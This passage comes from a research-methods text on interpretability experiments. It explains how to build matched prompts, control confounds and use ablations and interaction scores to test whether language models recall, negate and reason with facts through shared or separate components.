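| Plain | Eiffel Tower | Colosseum | France over Italy |
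| Negated | "indeed" | "not" | France over Italy |
| Counterfactual premise | Moved to Lyon | Moved to Rome | France over Italy |
| Inference | French landmarks use Peru, Italian ones Norway | French landmarks use Norway, Italian ones Peru | Peru over Norway |

For the Velmar Tower, the two plain versions place it in France and in Italy. The effect for each task is then

E = Δ(first version) − Δ(second version)

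where Δ is the logit difference between the two countries in the last column. Suppose a model prefers France by 5 with "indeed" and by 2 with "not" (invented numbers). The effect of negation is then 3. If an ablation removes all knowledge of where the tower is, both preferences fall to 0 and so does the effect. Scoring the negated prompt alone would instead show an improvement, because the lead of the wrong answer falls from 2 to 0.

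The subtraction also cancels any general preference for the word "France". The score still depends on the choice of countries, so researchers should check that it doesn't only reflect a general change in the output. Zhou and colleagues checked this by replacing their designated answers with random tokens 500 times. In every model, the shift for random tokens exceeded the shift for the designated answers in fewer than 1 in 500 draws.

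### Confounds and controls

A confound is a difference between the prompts that could produce the same result as the operation under study. The eight prompts and their partners already control for some confounds, and others need extra prompts or checks:

| Confound | Control |
|---|---|
| The negated prompt has an extra word | Put an inert word, "indeed", in the plain prompt |
| The model reacts to "not" whatever the sentence means | Add double negation |
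| The model copies its answer from the premise | Imply the answer without writing it (Rome, so Italy) |
| The model suppresses any repeated word | Add true premises |
| The conclusion is believable | Use true, false and nonsense content in the same logical form |
| Some answers are longer or of another type | Use only countries with single-token names |
| The model doesn't know the fact | Test every fact on the plain prompt first |
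| One task is harder than another | Match the tasks on baseline accuracy and effect size |
| The result depends on one phrasing | Use several wordings |

**Double negation.** Suppose a component lowers the score of the original answer whenever "not" appears. A single negation can't distinguish it from one that responds to the meaning of the sentence, but these four prompts can:

| Prompt | Answer |
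|---|---|
| It is indeed true that the Eiffel Tower is indeed in the country of | France |
| It is indeed true that the Eiffel Tower is not in the country of | Any other country |
| It is not true that the Eiffel Tower is indeed in the country of | Any other country |
| It is not true that the Eiffel Tower is not in the country of | France |

If the component responds only to the word, two negations should lower the score of "France" at least as much as one. If it responds to the meaning, its effect should largely disappear with two negations. The third prompt also places "not" before "Tower", where it can change the subject's vector, so comparing it with the second prompt shows whether the model then handles negation differently. Many smaller models may fail on double negation, and researchers should exclude those that do from this test.

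**True premises.** Heads that suppress repeated words, like the one McDougall and colleagues described in GPT-2 small, also occur in other models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked for the head that most lowered the score of a repeated name in each of three models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. From the last position, the heads it identified directed 93%, 34% and 53% of their attention to the name's second occurrence.

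To detect heads that suppress copying in general, researchers can compare "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy. The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" with the same prompt after replacing "Italy" with "France". As in the test by Campregher and colleagues, only these heads should lower the score of the true answer when the prompt states it.

**Content.** The same argument needs at least three versions:

- True: "Everything in France is in Europe. The Eiffel Tower is in France. So the Eiffel Tower is in" (Europe).
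- False: "Everything in France is in Asia. The Eiffel Tower is in France. So the Eiffel Tower is in" (Asia).
- Nonsense: "Everything in Blick is in Dorn. The Velmar Tower is in Blick. So the Velmar Tower is in" (Dorn).

Recall gives the right answer only in the true version, and copying the last place named in the premises never does. Components that apply the rule should matter in all three versions. Showing that the model responds to the logical form also requires invalid arguments. CounterLogic, the dataset by Joishy and colleagues, already varies the validity of arguments independently of their agreement with common knowledge.

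**Answer length.** Zhou and colleagues used mostly single-token answers. Where two answers shared their first tokens, they compared the scores at the first token that differed. Yoon and colleagues added up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer:

s(a) = log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + … 

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens allows longer answers but penalises them. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, a one-token answer has a probability of 0.5 and a three-token answer only 0.125. Using countries with single-token names avoids the problem, though which names are single tokens depends on the model.

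Prompts should use facts that the model can recall, because otherwise they can't show how it recalls or negates them. Dotsinski and colleagues therefore filtered the "Redefine" prompts again for each model, which left 6,098 for GPT-2 small and 13,120 for Llama 3.1 8B. When they reworded the second sentence as a question, they also checked that the model could answer it without the premise.

They also dropped every prompt on which the model gave neither the true nor the false answer after reading the premise. This makes the results easier to summarise, but it selects prompts by the behaviour under study. It is safer to filter on the plain prompt alone and report the other answers separately.

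The invented facts need the opposite check. If the researcher deletes "The Velmar Tower is in France", the model should not consistently favor France or Italy. If it still favors France, perhaps because the name sounds French, the researcher should rename the tower.

**Wording.** Zhou and colleagues put each question into four forms, including a list ("Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:") and a question with the start of an answer. Varying the negative word is riskier because it can change the meaning. For example, replacing "not" with "never" in "What is not the capital of India?" adds a claim about time. Yoon and colleagues built 126,756 pairs of prompts and removed 17% after another language model checked them. Most of the rejected prompts had failed a check on whether the negation applied to the whole original question, and 84% of those failures contained "never".

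Sometimes the plain prompt also has to change. The natural negation of "Who influenced this field?" is "Who did not influence this field?", which adds "did" as well as "not". Yoon and colleagues changed the plain version to "Who did influence this field?" so that the two differed only by "not".

### Real and invented worlds

*SynthWorlds* uses the same approach as the comparison between the Eiffel Tower and the Velmar Tower, on a larger scale. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two collections of documents with the same structure and the same connections between facts, one with real names and the other with invented ones. They started from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and renamed people, places and organisations consistently. For example, Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. One real-world question is about the namesake of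 the city where Ryan Reynolds was born (George Vancouver), and the matching question replaces Reynolds with the invented Derek Veylan.

The difference in performance is the knowledge advantage gap:

KA = P_R − P_S

where P_R is performance in the real world and P_S is performance in the synthetic one. On 1,200 questions that each combine two to four facts, six models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real versions without any documents and close to 0 on the invented ones. The second figure confirms that the models couldn't guess the invented answers.

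When the models received the relevant documents mixed with irrelevant ones, they did about as well in the invented world as in the real one, or better. Gu and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge can distract a model from the text. Comparing stored facts about real places with facts stated in the prompt about invented ones therefore changes both the source of the fact and the familiarity of the name. Adding prompts that state the real fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in France", would separate the two.

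*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė et al., 2025) generates a new fictional world for every test, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. A program creates family trees and friendships, gives each person a job and a hobby, and writes short articles from templates. It then generates questions and works out the answers in Prolog, a logic programming language, using rules such as "a nephew is the son of a sibling". The articles mention only immediate family, so a question about a nephew takes two steps and one about a second cousin takes five.

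PhantomWiki lets researchers vary the number of reasoning steps and the number of documents independently. Prolog also returns every correct answer to a question, which would be useful for negated questions, because their correct answers are all the people Prolog didn't list. But PhantomWiki has no matching real-world version. Gu and colleagues point out that when a model fails on purely invented material, the reasoning may be too hard or the model may lack background knowledge it normally relies on.

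Yoon and colleagues tested negation with both datasets but used only the invented half of SynthWorlds. Their stored facts come from PopQA and RippleEdits, whose topics and questions differ from those in SynthWorlds. Any difference they found between stored and given facts could therefore be due to the topic. Using both halves of SynthWorlds would remove this problem, but the questions would have to be easier for models to answer enough of them from memory.

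No existing dataset covers the whole design:

| Prompts | Source of the facts | Operations | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Stored | Plain, negated | Accuracy is about 95% on plain prompts and 50% on negated ones |
| Yoon and colleagues | Stored and given | Plain, negated | No inert word, and the stored and given facts aren't matched |
| "Redefine" prompts | Stored, with a false rival in the prompt | Counterfactual premise | The model can copy the expected answer |
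| CounterLogic | Given | Inference | No recall task |
| SynthWorlds | Matched real and invented | Questions with several steps | No negation or counterfactual premises |
| PhantomWiki | Given | Questions with several steps | No stored facts |
| Fartale and colleagues | Stored and given | Recall, reasoning | 60 questions, with very different materials for the two tasks |

### Finding the components and ablating them

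Researchers should find the components using half of the facts and test them on the other half. They have to split the prompts by fact, so that every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, for example, is in the same half. Otherwise the test would include facts they had already used to choose the components. Yoon and colleagues kept all versions of a question together for this reason.

On the first half, activation patching between the paired versions gives a set of components for each task. Swapping the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum finds the components for recall, and swapping "indeed" and "not" finds those for negation. Every set should contain the same number of attention heads and the same number of neurons. Whole MLPs are too coarse a unit because nearly every task depends on them.

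On the second half, researchers ablate each set in turn and measure the effect on all four tasks. If they use mean ablation, the choice of text to average over matters. *Copying Before Suppression* averaged each head's output over prompts with the same sentence template. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), a study of heads that copy words or their meanings, averaged over 1,024 documents of general text.

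Averaging within a template would work poorly for negation because all the negated prompts in a template contain "not". The average output would still carry the signal for "not", so a component that only passes on that signal would seem unimportant. Averaging over equal numbers of prompts from all four tasks, including both versions of each pair, would dilute that signal and remove information about the particular landmark.

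Each ablation needs a comparison with many random sets that contain the same number of heads and neurons from the same layers, because removing a single random set could be unusually harmless. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) removes heads gradually and plots accuracy for three orders of removal, starting with heads that combine information, heads that mainly preserve it, or random heads. The curves show whether a result depends on the chosen cutoff between important and unimportant heads.

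If two sets share components, researchers should also separately ablate the shared components and those unique to each set, because the shared components may not explain either set's effect. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, seven pairs of sets shared heads. Removing only the shared heads never produced the intended impairment on either task, and neither did removing only the heads unique to one set.

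### Testing the interaction

Let D(X, T) be the drop in the effect for task T after ablating the components found for task X, minus the average drop after ablating matched random sets. For two tasks A and B, the interaction is

I(A, B) = [D(A, A) − D(B, A)] + [D(B, B) − D(A, B)]

Each bracket compares two ablations on the same task. A double dissociation requires both brackets to be positive. A large value in one bracket can make the sum positive even if the other is negative, so researchers need to report the two brackets separately.

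The following numbers are invented. They show drops in logits for a model whose normal effect is 6 on every task:

| Components ablated | Plain | Negated | Premise | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Negation | 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Premise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Inference | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.2 |

For negation and inference, the interaction is (3.6 − 0.3) + (4.2 − 0.2) = 7.3. Both differences are large, so this is a clear double dissociation.

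For recall and negation, the sum is (4.0 − 0.3) + (3.6 − 3.0) = 4.3, and the first bracket contributes 3.7 of it. Ablating the recall components harms negation almost as much as ablating the negation components does, and the remaining difference of 0.6 could be due to chance. If, for example, there are 100 test facts and the difference has a standard deviation of 4 across them, its standard error is 4/√100 = 0.4 and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.4, which includes zero.

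The calculation has to count facts, not prompts. Four wordings of one fact aren't four independent pieces of evidence.

Logit differences suit this test better than accuracies because accuracies can create an interaction where there is none. For example, an ablation might lower the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one by 2 on each of two tasks. If the difference starts at 5 on the first task and 1 on the second, the probability of the right answer, out of those two answers, falls from 99% to 95% on the first and from 73% to 27% on the second. The drop in probability is more than ten times as large on the second task, even though the logit difference fell by the same amount on both.

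### What three hypotheses predict

| Hypothesis | Ablating recall components harms | Ablating negation components harms | Interaction of recall and negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared mechanism | All four tasks | All four tasks | Near zero |
| Separate mechanisms | Plain prompts only | Negated prompts only | Large, with both brackets positive |
| Shared retrieval, separate operations | All four tasks | Negated prompts only | First bracket positive, second uncertain |

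If one mechanism performs all four tasks, the rows of the four-by-four table should look alike, because each set would contain mostly the same components. If the mechanisms are separate, only the diagonal should contain large numbers. If separate operations act on shared retrieval, the whole first row and the diagonal should contain large numbers. The invented table fits this third pattern.

The interaction alone can't separate the last two hypotheses, because it can be positive under both. They differ in how much ablating the recall components reduces the negation effect. In the invented table, ablating recall lowers the negation effect by 3.0, while ablating negation lowers the recall effect by only 0.3.

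The stored inference prompt is a weak test of whether recall and inference use separate mechanisms. The model needs to know that the Eiffel Tower is in France to apply the rule, so ablating the recall components should harm inference unless the model can get that fact another way. The prompt about the Velmar Tower is more informative because it supplies the location. If ablating the recall components harms inference there too, applying the rule depends on them for something other than recalling the location.

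The second column can also show what the recall components do. If they supply facts from the weights, ablating them should have little effect on performance on the plain and negated prompts about the Velmar Tower. It should still lower performance on the prompts with a premise if the same components supply the fact that Rome is in Italy. If the recall components carry an answer to the end of the prompt, wherever that answer came from, ablating them should lower performance in both columns.

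The pattern may vary between models. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* separately ablated heads that copy exact tokens and heads that copy meanings. In the Llama models, the two kinds of copying were fairly distinct. In OLMo-2-7B, ablating the meaning heads also made the model worse at copying nonsense tokens. In Pythia, ablating the exact-token heads also made the model worse at translating and at naming synonyms and antonyms, perhaps because Pythia saw far less text in training. We therefore shouldn't choose between the three hypotheses based on results from one model family.

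### Backup components

Backup heads may take over after an ablation on one task but not on another. Suppose the recall components in the invented table contribute 4.0 to the plain effect, but backup heads restore 70% of this, so the measured drop is only 1.2. If the backup heads stay inactive on negated prompts, the drop there is still 3.0. Recall components would then seem to matter more for negation than for recall, and the interaction would fall from 4.3 to 1.5.

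To check whether later components compensate for an ablation, researchers can repeat it while holding those components at their normal values. A much larger drop than in the ordinary ablation suggests that they were compensating. The heads whose outputs changed most in the ordinary ablation are the likely backups, and researchers can then ablate them together with the original set. Freezing the later components also blocks normal effects that pass through them, so it can't replace the ordinary ablation.

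*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* notes that larger models may have more redundant heads and more distributed pathways, which would make performance decline more gradually as heads are ablated. A small drop in a large model is therefore weak evidence that the ablated heads play no part in the task.

### Unequal difficulty

An unspecific ablation can also produce a positive interaction when one task starts with a much larger effect. Suppose the normal effect is 6 on plain prompts and 1 on negated ones. Ablating set A removes 75% of any effect, whatever the task, and ablating set B removes 50%:

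| Ablation | Drop on plain prompts | Drop on negated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Set B | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Neither set is specific to a task, but the interaction is still positive, at (4.5 − 3.0) + (0.5 − 0.75) = 1.25. The second bracket is negative because set A does more damage than the other set to both tasks.

Dividing each drop by the normal effect would remove this false interaction, but the result is unreliable when the normal effect is small, because a change of 0.3 is 5% of an effect of 6 and 30% of an effect of 1. It's better to choose facts and wordings that give similar effects and accuracies from the start. Less familiar landmarks make recall harder, and a few worked examples in the prompt can make negation easier, as long as every task gets the same number of examples.

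Matching can introduce its own error. If researchers keep only the negated prompts with the largest effects, some of those effects will be large by chance and will shrink when measured again, even without an ablation. Researchers can avoid this by selecting facts using two of the wordings and measuring the effects using the other two.

Prompt sets should also include plain tasks of increasing difficulty, like those Poulis and colleagues used for truth probes. For example, "The Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are both in the country of" requires two facts but no negation. If ablating the negation components harms performance on such prompts as much as on equally difficult negated ones, the components probably support difficult prompts in general.
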